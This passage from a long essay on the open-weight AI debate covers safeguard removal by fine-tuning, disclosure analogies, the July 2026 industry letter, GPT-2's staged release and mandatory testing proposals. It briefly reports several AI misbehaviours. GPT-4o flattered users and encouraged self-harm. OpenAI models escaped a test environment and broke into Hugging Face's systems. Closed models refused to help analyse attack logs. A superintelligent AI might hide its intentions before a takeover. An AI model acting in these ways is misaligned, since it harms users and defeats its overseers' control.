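Her strongest examples concern training data. Because EleutherAI publishes its data, people can check whether a model learned from their writing, or whether an answer is new or memorised. They cannot do this with the weights alone, and Biderman complained that even companies that released trained models were starting to withhold how they had trained them. Her case was therefore for fully open models, and it only partly supports the typical open-weight release. She was also asking Congress to fund computing power for groups like hers.

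Researchers have since done much of the work EleutherAI hoped for. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, note that the release of DeepSeek R1 let independent researchers do safety research on a model close to the frontier. Many of these studies need to look at or change the numbers inside a model, which an ordinary service doesn't allow. But not all research on weak safeguards needs public weights. Several studies they cite removed safeguards through companies' own fine-tuning services.

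In a 2025 experiment, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues found a way to make open models safer. They removed text about biological hazards from a model's training data, so that it never learned the material. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the model was more than ten times as resistant to later fine-tuning in that subject as models given safeguards after training. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, but it also removed many harmless documents.

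Casper and colleagues report that a similar method did not work on OpenAI's gpt-oss. They add that nobody yet knows whether filtering can separate offensive hacking from defensive security, since the two draw on much the same knowledge. The filtering experiment also required control over training, so openly published data and training code, which EleutherAI provides, help more with such work than finished weights do.

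### Where models differ from software

Disclosure works well for software because several conditions usually hold at once, but an open model meets few of them. As Shevlane and Dafoe explain, a programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and users receive it over the internet, often automatically. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves, so keeping it secret protects people less than it seems to.

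Faults are harder to find in a model's weights than in source code. A programmer can read source code and see which line is wrong, but cannot read weights that way. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares open-weight models such as Llama 3 to proprietary desktop software, which people can run on their own machines without seeing how it was written. It compares only fully open models, such as GPT-NeoX, to open-source software. Outsiders can still test how an open-weight model behaves and study its internal workings, so having more people examine it does help, but they find faults more slowly and can rarely be sure they have found them all.

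Repair is also harder, because developers have trouble removing dangerous knowledge once a model has learned it. Users can also train away a model's safeguards, and Casper and colleagues report that people have published thousands of language models altered this way. Users can even weaken safeguards by accident when they fine-tune a model on harmless data.

A developer who has a fix must still get it to users. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI switched everyone back to the previous version. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month.

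Developers of open-source software, like developers of open models, can't recall old copies. But someone running a web server with a known flaw has good reason to install the patch, because they are the likely victim of an attack, whereas someone using a model to plan an attack wants the version without the new safeguards. The comparison with software therefore holds fairly well for faults that hurt the model's own users, such as bias or a hidden back door, but not for misuse.

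Misuse may also exploit a weakness outside the model. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone. The attack worked because people recognise one another by voice, a useful habit that a software update cannot change. Warning the public that recordings and articles may be fake helps a little, but it can also make people distrust genuine ones. Automatic detection is limited too. In research on Grover, a model built to study fake news, a detector was used to screen out the articles it could recognise, and the remaining ones were harder to detect.

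Physical systems can be just as hard to fix. In 2003 a security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. Locksmiths called him irresponsible because the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They did not consider the other benefits of publication, so their conclusion does not settle whether openness is better overall.

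They were writing when the main worry was fake text. Models that find flaws in software bring the argument partly back to software security, where it began, because defenders can use the same models to find and patch the flaws. The comparison is most persuasive here, provided that defenders patch flaws faster than attackers exploit them. Most of the flaws Anthropic's team had found with Mythos Preview were still unpatched when the company announced the model in April 2026. If it had published the weights that month, attackers could have searched for the same flaws while maintainers were still working through the reports.

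Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, argue that security teams can adapt an open model and run it on their own machines, so they can respond to attacks faster and depend less on a few companies. Testers can also imitate real attackers more closely when they have the same model and tools. A hospital or small software project that no company has chosen as a partner does benefit in these ways. A service open to every defender could provide some of the same benefits, but it would not let defenders modify the model or keep sensitive data in-house.

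The framework comes from Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open models. Z.AI has an interest in defending such releases, which makes the framework's concessions more credible. The framework accepts that nobody can take back released weights, and concludes that developers should take precautions at a lower level of measured danger if they plan to release weights than if they plan to offer the model as a service.

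Biderman replies that closed models fail too, and that outsiders often cannot tell. This is a good reason to let independent researchers examine a model's weights, but it doesn't by itself require the developer to give them to everyone. The developer could lend them to a university or a government institute under supervision. But the developer would usually choose the examiners, and might prefer ones unlikely to embarrass it.

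A more technical reply is to build protection into the model before anyone downloads it, as the filtering experiment tried to do. EleutherAI now works on safeguards for open-weight models that are meant to survive fine-tuning. If these safeguards work, they will largely answer the objection that nobody can patch a released model. They also change what openness contributes to safety, because the developer has to find the dangerous capability before outsiders can examine the model.

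## The view that closed AI concentrates power

Some defenders of open weights want them published mainly because a closed model, even one with no hidden faults, would give its owner power over everyone who relied on it. In *The Future is for Everyone*, an August 2026 essay, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued against the claim that only "an extreme concentration of power" can keep people safe from AI. He wrote that hoping for a benevolent absolute power has not worked out well in the past.

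Proponents argue that closed AI makes customers dependent on the company that provides it, which can raise its price, refuse certain tasks, change how the model behaves or close a customer's account. Someone with a copy of the weights can keep using the model regardless. Customers who never download anything benefit too, because the company has a reason to treat them well if they could leave. On this view, wide possession of strong models is a safeguard that doesn't depend on the good intentions of the people who run the leading laboratories or the governments that regulate them.

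Events in the summer of 2026 support the point about dependence. According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*, Anthropic disputed how serious a security flaw was, the US government responded with export controls, and the company's Fable and Mythos models were offline for nearly three weeks. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that in July, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of the hosting site Hugging Face. Commercial closed models refused to help Hugging Face analyse the attack logs because of security concerns, so it used open models that it could run itself.

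Customers of a closed laboratory can also switch to a rival, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all sell strong models. This competition protects people fairly well against high prices, but less well when every company refuses the same task, as Hugging Face found, or when all the companies answer to one government.

Someone who holds this view can accept that open release will make some attacks easier. Nobody can take back published weights, but it may also be very hard to remove a company or government that has gained overwhelming power. Which risk people prefer to take will depend on how likely and how bad they think each one is, and neither likelihood nor severity can be measured well in advance.

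But keeping weights private can also restrain the powerful. In February 2026 the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic after a fight over whether it could use the company's model Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Anthropic could refuse because it controlled access. If it had published the weights, the Pentagon could have downloaded them. Open weights give a surveillance agency the same model as a dissident, and the agency has far more computers to run it on.

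### An older suspicion of gatekeepers

The open-knowledge movements were similarly suspicious of gatekeepers. Richard Stallman argued for free software because he believed that whoever controls a program controls its users. The Budapest signatories and Aaron Swartz objected to publishers restricting readers' access to research that scholars had given away. In each case, someone charges for access to something that costs almost nothing to copy, and the remedy is to let everyone have a copy.

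Supporters of open AI cite only part of this history. In *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, a July 2024 letter, Zuckerberg compared Meta's Llama models with Linux, the open-source operating system that overtook the closed versions of Unix. The companies behind the July 2026 letter on open weights also named open-source software as their model. Neither letter cites open access, so the connection with that movement is only a resemblance.

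The case for free software also fits this argument less well than it first appears to. Stallman would consider a thousand small companies selling nonfree programs as unjust as one giant, whereas someone worried about concentrated power would much prefer the thousand companies. That person could also accept a licence that Stallman would reject, such as one that charges large firms, as long as many people end up with strong models.

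### The letter of July 2026

On 17 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, which it said rivalled the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. Three days later, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that the release had revived US government efforts to restrict such models. The year before, the Commerce Department had considered putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which would have cut off American access without a licence. The White House had considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who feared stifling innovation had stopped these plans, but some of those officials had since left.

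David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, blamed the leading closed laboratories, which he said "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". One anonymous source told Axios that these laboratories or their allies proposed a ban every three to five months. Anthropic denied ever advocating one. A single anonymous source isn't enough to establish who sought a ban, but the accusation shows how the dispute looked to people who distrusted the big laboratories.

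The companies responded on 24 July with a three-page letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It opens with the "early open-source software pioneers" of the 1980s, who challenged the belief that software would advance only if companies kept tight control of their code. The signatories point out that most of the internet now runs on software from that community and argue that open weights can do the same for AI. They expect open weights to lower costs, increase competition and prevent customers from being locked into one provider.

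The letter's history is slightly inaccurate. Programmers adopted the name "open source" in 1998, and the best-known pioneer of the 1980s was Stallman, who still rejects the label. The letter mentions neither him nor free software. Its signatories argue for American leadership and "institutional sovereignty", meaning that organisations should control the technology they run on, rather than for the user's freedom, which was Stallman's concern. They also present distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs, as part of a tradition of building on existing technology that goes back to open source. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, found this the one surprising part of the letter. The claim stretches the tradition, because programmers who built on open-source code had permission from the people who wrote it, while closed laboratories often forbid distillation.

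The signatories concede more about the dangers than EleutherAI did in 2021. They write that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", that developers lose control of a model once they release it, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They answer that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. They also repeat the argument that a model becomes safer when many people examine it, and add that a few closed models would be single points of failure. This is a reasonable case against a general ban, but the only attacks they discuss are cyberattacks. They do not mention biological weapons or say whether any model would be too dangerous to publish. They want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", which suggests waiting for damage before acting.

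The open-weights letter initially had 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Palantir, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not signed and that no signatory sold access to a closed frontier model. Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend. By 3 August, Microsoft's copy of the letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), listed more than 270 signatories, including Amazon and EleutherAI. Anthropic still did not sign, and replied that less dangerous open models are a public good but that the most capable models, open or closed, should be tested before release.

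Axios observed that a company's business model predicts its position fairly well. Nvidia sells chips, and every additional model that people can run themselves increases demand for those chips. Shepard (2026) made the same point in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* and noted that the letter did not mention China or Moonshot. The signatories also asked for more computing power for start-ups and researchers, much of which would presumably come from Nvidia's chips.

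OpenAI and Google are exceptions because they mainly sell closed models. But they gave up little by signing, since the letter contains requests to the government and does not commit any signatory to publishing a model. OpenAI's head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, had recently warned that a world dominated by open-weight models could be "a dystopian hellscape", according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. The long list of signatories is therefore good evidence that companies opposed a ban, but weak evidence that they all thought frontier weights should be public.

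For a while, the American government's position was close to the signatories'. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the White House's new framework for reviewing powerful models explicitly did not restrict open models after release. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought the administration seemed more afraid of "a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition. Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (2026) pointed out that by mid-October the administration had not put any Chinese open-weight company on the Entity List over distillation. In November, however, The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* described a new Commerce Department rule and a wider clampdown on how Chinese companies develop their models.

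### What Meta and DeepSeek say about their reasons

Zuckerberg's 2024 letter is the best-known corporate argument against concentrated power in AI. Fortune (2025) quotes his claim that open source is "necessary for a positive AI future" because it spreads the benefits and stops a few companies from holding all the power. He also acknowledged Meta's own interests, complaining that Apple had limited what Meta could build on its platforms and explaining that Meta could afford to give Llama away because it did not make its money by selling access to models.

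A year later he was more guarded, writing in a letter on superintelligence that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source" (reprinted in MacDailyNews' *Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg*, 2025). Over the next year the company released some models openly but kept others proprietary, including its best, Muse Spark. In August 2026 it moved back toward open releases. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, reported that Meta had released a family of small models for laptops and promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market. She suggested that Meta might be trying to regain momentum after its recent models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

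Meta kept the promise on 15 October, when *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced a model with 816 billion parameters that can run on two high-end Apple desktop computers. Meta gave the model extra safety training because the weights would be public, and said it met the thresholds in the company's own safety framework. The licence has "limited commercial terms", which let many developers use the model for free. The release transfers power by the standard of the concentration argument, since a small firm can now run a strong model in its own office. The model is not open source by the 1998 definition, and Meta now calls it open-weight.

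Zuckerberg warned in 2024 and again in 2026 against a few companies controlling AI, but in between Meta kept its own best model closed. The state of competition seems to explain Meta's decisions better than a principle it suspended and resumed within two years, although Zuckerberg could say that Meta was being careful about safety, as he had said in 2025 it would be.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave different reasons for open-sourcing his company's work. In a July 2024 interview, translated into English in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, an interviewer asked him how the company would protect its lead. UTS's *What does the man behind DeepSeek want?* quotes his answer that DeepSeek loses nothing by publishing its code and papers, because its value lies in its team. He added that for technical people "being followed is a real sense of achievement", and that open-sourcing is more cultural than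 commercial. Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, a January 2025 news report, adds his remark that a company that does this will have "soft power".

This resembles Robert Merton's observation that scientists give up ownership of a discovery and receive recognition in return, though Liang did not mention Merton. Offering engineers recognition can also help a company recruit better ones. In leaked minutes of a later meeting, discussed in ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, Liang explained to investors how DeepSeek earns money from open-weight models. An executive might well stress culture to a journalist and revenue to investors, and both accounts could be true.

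Liang's view also raises a problem for the concentration argument. He thought a closed company's advantage would be short-lived because OpenAI could not stop others from catching up. If he was right, secrecy alone does not secure lasting power. One reply is that followers catch up partly by studying what other laboratories publish. Another is that if the followers also kept their models private, users would still have only a handful of companies to choose from.

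### Whether open models spread power

In *Open (For Business)* (2023), David Widder, whose interviews with deepfake developers appear above, and his co-authors Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker argue that companies use the language of openness for business ends. They accept that the most open AI systems let outsiders inspect, reuse and extend them, but deny that this alone makes the industry more democratic. Building a large model still takes computing power, data and human labour on a scale that only a few companies can afford, and offering it to many users also takes a great deal of computing power.

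In their view, large companies can gain power even by releasing their work openly. If outside developers build on a company's free tools, the company can use their work in its own products and set the standards for everyone else. Meta, for example, created PyTorch, the framework it now recommends for customising Muse Spark Open. Companies can also invoke openness to ask for lighter regulation. The 2026 letter fits this criticism well, because software and chip companies signed it even though its opening argument comes from a movement that began by taking control away from software companies.

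Kimi K3 shows how far hosting can relieve the shortage of computing power. Moonshot had to stop taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling the model because demand exceeded its computing capacity. Once the weights were public, other companies could offer the model. Willison (2026) counted seven providers on one marketplace, most of them charging the same price as Moonshot. Users could therefore switch providers if one cut them off, but they did not get a lower price. Moonshot also keeps some control over the largest hosts, because the licence requires companies that sell the model as a service to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot if their annual revenue exceeds $20 million.

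The use of open models is also very uneven. Cailean Osborne, Jennifer Ding and Hannah Rose Kirk found in *The AI Community Building the Future?* (2024) that 1% of the models on Hugging Face accounted for 99% of downloads, while more than 70% had no downloads at all. Many of the little-used models are probably experiments or slight variations, so these figures make people's choices look more limited than they are. A popular open model also gives its developer less control than a popular service does, because each user keeps a copy. But the developer still chooses the training data and decides whether to release a new version.

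Some American politicians worry about dependence on that next version. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint investigation with the House's committee on the Chinese Communist Party, concluded in November that China uses open weights to make other countries dependent on its technology. The report quotes researchers at a Chinese state academy who described combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". It adds that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. If it did, companies could keep using models they had already downloaded, but those models would be outdated within months. The committees are not neutral about China, but their first recommendation is to build an American alternative rather than to do without open models.

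Defenders of openness can reply that a company's financial motive doesn't make its argument wrong. Nvidia would profit from open weights whether or not they spread power, just as Anthropic and OpenAI profit from selling access whether or not closed models are safer. Some people without chips or models to sell reach the same conclusion as Meta. Matt Lane, a lawyer at the digital-rights group Fight for the Future, told Fortune (2026) that Zuckerberg was "annoyingly out of touch on his best day" but right that open-source AI is important. Lane also warned that only Meta would benefit if everyone used Meta's systems, even fully open ones, and hoped for as much competition as possible.

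The reply is correct, and it applies to every claim in the letter that outsiders can check, such as whether a customer can run a model without the developer's permission. Motives matter more when the safeguard depends on what a company will do next. Old weights become less useful as a check on power when much stronger closed models appear, so somebody has to keep publishing new ones. A company that publishes because it is behind may stop when it takes the lead, and Meta's record gives some reason to expect this. People who want open weights to protect them from concentrated power would do better to rely on several developers with different interests, or on public funding, than on one chief executive's stated principles.

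### Waiting for the first disaster

Scott Alexander, a blogger in the loose community of people worried that AI could destroy humanity, calls himself neutral but opposes a ban on open weights for now. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, published on Astral Codex Ten in August 2026, he argues that open weights are the only way for users to truly own an AI, and that they could determine whether people enter the future as "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs". He also expects criminals to use them for hacking and perhaps terrorism, and doubts that open release can last.

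His case against a pre-emptive ban is mainly political. Governments hate paying to prevent a disaster and overreact once one has happened. He would therefore use scarce political influence only on dangers where the first warning would come too late, such as a takeover by a superintelligent AI, which would hide its intentions until it was sure of winning. He expects hacking, by contrast, to cause billions of dollars in damage, followed by a panic and a ban, long before the internet collapses.

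Alexander finds bioterrorism scarier but applies the same reasoning. Most bioterrorists are incompetent, and the median non-state attack listed on Wikipedia killed nobody. He argues that AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so a small attack should alarm governments before a huge one is possible. The best objection, which he raises himself, is that attacks are so rare, and AI improves so quickly, that nobody might attempt a small attack before a huge one becomes possible. He thinks it more likely that AI will make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and that hacking alone will get people's attention.

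The weak point of his plan is that after the warning, a government could forbid new releases but could not recall the weights people had already downloaded, including those of the model behind the attack. The plan therefore works only if no model already in circulation by then can do something much worse than that attack. He takes some comfort in his estimate that open models trail closed ones by about six months, which would give companies with stronger closed models that long to prepare. In cybersecurity the gap may be a little shorter. The House Homeland Security Committee cites an American developer's finding that in September 2026 an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu built exploits about as well as Mythos Preview had five months earlier.

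Alexander's account of how AI has changed also implies a limit on how much independence open weights can offer. He opposed OpenAI's original plan to be open because he thought that anyone with a leading model could then become a leading laboratory. He is less worried now because training a better model takes so much computing power that people who download one can use it but not improve on it. They therefore depend on whoever can afford to train the next model.

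## The view that some capabilities should be withheld

People who want to withhold some AI capabilities usually do not object to open models in general. They make an exception for a model or finding that could help someone kill large numbers of people or cripple systems that a whole country relies on.

Researchers who favor withholding some capabilities argue that nobody can take back published weights, and that while the benefits of a release add up over all its users, a single user may be enough to cause a catastrophe. Suppose a million people download a model, and each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of using it to start a pandemic. The chance that at least one of them does is about 63%. Nobody knows the real figures, and they may be far lower, because hardly anyone wants to start a pandemic and most who tried would fail. But a model that supplied the missing expertise would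 make failure less likely.

Defence can also be very slow. In Anthropic's July 2026 statement on open weights, chief executive Dario Amodei worried that capable models could help people quickly turn pandemic viruses into weapons using widely available materials. Protecting the public would take years even in the best case, as it did with Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up COVID-19 vaccines. Software flaws are usually much quicker to fix, so the same reasoning gives less support for keeping them secret for long.

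Some defenders of openness accept that some capabilities should be withheld. In The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), Stanford researcher Hugh Zhang urged OpenAI to release its language model. He also thought society had to restrict both the materials and the knowledge needed for sufficiently destructive technologies, because "Earth would be a graveyard" if anyone could build an atom bomb from parts and instructions found online. He disagreed with OpenAI about whether a language model was that destructive.

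### An email and a report

OpenAI's founders discussed the limits of openness almost as soon as they promised it. The company began in December 2015 as a non-profit that would "freely collaborate" with others. On 2 January 2016 Demis Hassabis, head of the rival laboratory DeepMind, wrote to OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk that open-sourcing AI would not solve the safety problem and might make it worse. He linked to an essay by Scott Alexander. Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reprints the exchange from the court case *Musk v. Altman*.

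Ilya Sutskever, another founder, summarised Alexander's argument for his colleagues. If AI suddenly began to improve very fast, and a safe system was harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware build the unsafe one. Sutskever concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that everyone should benefit from the results, "but it's totally OK to not share the science", and Musk agreed.

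Sutskever added in brackets that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term, "for recruitment purposes". OpenAI (2024) quoted the email in its public answer to Musk's lawsuit but ended the quotation just before those words. Sutskever had a safety argument against openness seven years before OpenAI had a leading product to protect, so the argument was not simply an excuse invented later. But he also valued openness partly because it attracted staff.

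The idea reached a wider audience in February 2018, when *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) asked whether AI researchers should sometimes delay or withhold publication of a finding. Its 26 authors included Amodei, then at OpenAI, and a member of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which had backed Daniel Bernstein's fight to publish encryption code. The paper suggested looking into risk assessments before publication, services that let customers use a system without seeing how it works, and sharing some results only among trusted organisations. Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview eight years later resembled the last two suggestions.

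Brundage and colleagues named biosecurity as an example, but they did not take a rule of secrecy from it. They admired its debate about gain-of-function research, in which scientists make an organism more dangerous to understand a threat, as "a model of the kind of discussion we see as healthy". The best-known round of that debate, over H5N1 bird flu, had ended with both disputed papers in print. Brundage and colleagues took their precedent for delay from coordinated disclosure in computer security.

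They wrote that responsible disclosure and more secure systems could reduce the risk from less capable attackers, though a well-funded government could still steal the code. They also warned laboratories not to cite misuse as an excuse for secrecy "when the real motivation is about corporate competitiveness".

### GPT-2, held back and then released

OpenAI tried out these ideas a year later. On 14 February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. GPT-2 could continue a prompt for several paragraphs in fairly coherent English. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) warned that people might use it to write misleading news, impersonate others, or produce abuse and spam in bulk. OpenAI therefore published a paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full model,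 the training code and the dataset.

The company wasn't sure its decision was right. It called the decision an experiment and admitted that other researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time for discussion. It pointed out that researchers in biotechnology and cybersecurity had long debated responsible publication. The 2018 report clearly influenced the post, since Amodei, Jack Clark and Miles Brundage, three of the seven people who wrote the post, had also worked on the report.

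The decision to withhold GPT-2 annoyed many machine-learning researchers. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, they suspected it was a bid for media attention and thought it harmed academic norms of openness and made the work harder to check. People in AI policy mostly approved, even if they did not think GPT-2 was especially risky. Professional habit probably explains some of this split, but so does self-interest, since the policy specialists had not planned to use the model.

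Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, felt that the critics had not made a careful argument for release, so he tried to make one. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (Howard, 2019), he estimated that reproducing the model would cost about $100,000. A foreign government planning to disrupt an election could easily afford that, but the small organisations that might help people recognise and answer the propaganda could not. Withholding the model might therefore hinder defenders more than the most serious attackers.

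But Howard also thought that a delay of a couple of months would give people time to prepare, as it does in computer security, and he did not want AI researchers to get used to releasing threats without warning. His conclusion about whether OpenAI should publish was "Frankly, I don't know." He agreed with OpenAI about the danger but was unsure who would be able to use the extra time.

Zhang objected more firmly. He separated destructive technologies, which do physical harm, from deceptive ones. For deceptive technologies, he made the same inoculation argument as the deepfake developers, using Photoshop as his example. He also pointed out that the unicorns in GPT-2's showcase story had four horns. He thought OpenAI should, at most, commit to publishing the model on a fixed date in the near future.

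Another Stanford student, Eric Zelikman, replied in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* (2019). He argued that people tell each other most things in words, and that a machine that writes endless short comments can make an opinion look popular even if no single comment is convincing. Knowing that such machines exist does not help a reader tell which comments are real. This is a good answer to the Photoshop comparison. Zelikman conceded that large corporations and governments could build their own version, so he wanted laws as well as restraint by laboratories.

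He also called GPT-2 a "toy example" on which the field could practise before the stakes rose. If a laboratory practises by raising the alarm over a model that turns out to be fairly harmless, people may take the next alarm less seriously, a risk he did not discuss.

In May, OpenAI replaced its initial refusal with what it called staged release, publishing larger versions one at a time and looking for harm between releases.

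| Month in 2019 | Largest version OpenAI had published | What it said at that point |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Misuse of the full model was a concern |
| May | 355 million | Many others could already train a similar model |
| August | 774 million | More than five groups had told OpenAI they had replicated GPT-2 |
| November | 1.5 billion, the full model | It had seen no strong evidence of misuse |

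Four universities and institutes studied the models under agreements with OpenAI. In Cornell research that OpenAI described in August, 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from *The New York Times*, although a person had picked out some of GPT-2's better articles. The Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including jihadist Islamism and white supremacy. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, but the company considered the detector too unreliable to use by itself.

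Withholding GPT-2 also depended on other people's restraint. Connor Leahy, later of EleutherAI, announced that he had replicated the model and would publish his version in defiance of OpenAI. After talking with the company and other researchers, he kept it private.

OpenAI explained that it published the full model in November because readers gave its text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, only slightly above the 6.72 they gave the August version. It also noted that determined people could build such a model anyway. The comparison of scores is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI had released the August version itself. The full model scored clearly higher than the May version, which received 6.07. The small increases had added up, as they can whenever a developer considers only the risk that each release adds to the last.

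The lack of visible misuse does not settle whether OpenAI had been too cautious either. Until the full model was released, the public had only the smaller versions, and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know about every threat. The episode does show that a laboratory could withhold a model for nine months, keep talking to its critics and then release it.

### "Flat out, we were wrong"

OpenAI did not do the same with its later leading models. When it announced GPT-4 in March 2023, it left details of the model's size, training data and methods out of the technical report, citing competition and safety. Sutskever, by then chief scientist, defended this decision to James Vincent of The Verge in *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research* (2023). "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong," he said of OpenAI's earlier openness. He argued that publishing AI made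 no sense if it was going to become unbelievably powerful, and he expected this to be obvious to everyone within a few years.

The apology is odd given the 2016 email, in which Sutskever had already treated openness as temporary. He also acknowledged that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side". The next month, in Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023), an interviewer asked him whether money had driven the change. He answered that existing models were not capable enough for safety to be the reason, but that one day they would be. His example was an AI that could set up a biological research laboratory by itself, renting the space and hiring the technicians. He thought open-sourcing models below some such threshold was "a great thing", because it kept power from concentrating in a few companies.

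This admission deserves some trust because it went against the speaker's own interest, and it makes GPT-4 poor evidence that laboratories close their models for safety. It does not refute the argument about a threshold. Critics such as Ben Schmidt of the software company Nomic AI said that without knowing GPT-4's training data, people could not tell where the model would fail. Sutskever agreed that it would be good for more people to study such models, and said that OpenAI gave some academics access.

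Commercial motives could also push OpenAI towards openness. In an October 2022 email to the board, quoted by Willison (2026), chief executive Sam Altman said he wanted to release a small open model before a rival did, to discourage others from releasing similar ones and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". In early 2025, after DeepSeek's success, he said OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on openness (Fortune, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’*, 2025). According to Nathan Lambert's *Some thoughts on OpenAI returning to open releases*, an executive said the company had returned to open weights because developers and other customers had asked for them. Sutskever's forecast that everyone would come to see open-sourcing as unwise had not come true even at OpenAI.

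### Mythos Preview and the call for testing

Anthropic had much better evidence of danger when it limited the release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 than OpenAI had for GPT-2 in 2019. OpenAI had imagined what a spammer might do with its model, while Anthropic had watched Mythos Preview write working exploits. OpenAI's partners studied the model's risks, but Anthropic's used the model to find and fix flaws in their own products before attackers had anything similar (Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks*, 2026). This partly addresses Howard's worry that a delay is wasted if defenders have nothing to work with.

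Anthropic withheld the model but published a 244-page model card, a document describing what a model can do and how it behaves. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the company had never before published one for a model it was not selling. Outsiders could examine the reasons for the restriction more closely than they could examine GPT-4, though they still had to trust many of the measurements.

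The restriction on the general public lasted about nine weeks. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, which passes risky requests to an older and weaker model, according to mythos.one, a website that tracks these releases. Anthropic offers Fable 5 as a service and has kept the weights of all these models private. Its case for delay was therefore about who could use the model's hacking skills, while a publisher of open weights would have had to decide that and whether to release the weights at the same time.

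Amodei explained his position on open weights on 27 July, after Anthropic had declined to sign the industry letter defending them. He rejected a ban on Chinese open models. His greatest fear was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than America's and use it for conquest or repression, which it could do just as well with a secret model as with a public one. He also argued that barring American businesses from using these models would do nothing to prevent misuse, since "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

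He asked instead for tighter controls on chip exports, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He admitted that the tests would have to be global to work, and thought China might agree because it also wants to avoid a man-made pandemic.

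The letter's signatories had argued that wide access helps defenders. Amodei thought it "at least as likely" that attackers would gain more, and gave biology as his example. He did not claim to know, and wanted tests before release to settle the question. Such tests can show whether a model helps someone design a dangerous virus, but not how quickly a country would make and distribute a vaccine, which his argument also depends on.

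Amodei's proposal is also stricter than "no ban" may suggest. Testing is of little use unless developers must change or withhold models that fail. A better filter might fix a closed model, but an open model would need safeguards that users cannot remove. He mentioned research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training models in separable parts as one promising approach. If such methods don't work well enough, mandatory testing would in practice forbid the most capable open models while permitting similar closed ones.

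### Published and unpublished attacks on encryption

In late 2026, AI models began to produce findings that raised the same question without anyone releasing a model. On 16 November, Anthropic gave several outside cryptographers results on lattice cryptography, a leading kind of encryption meant to resist future quantum computers, and published them two weeks later. The most striking result was a new quantum attack on some of the mathematical problems behind the American standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA.

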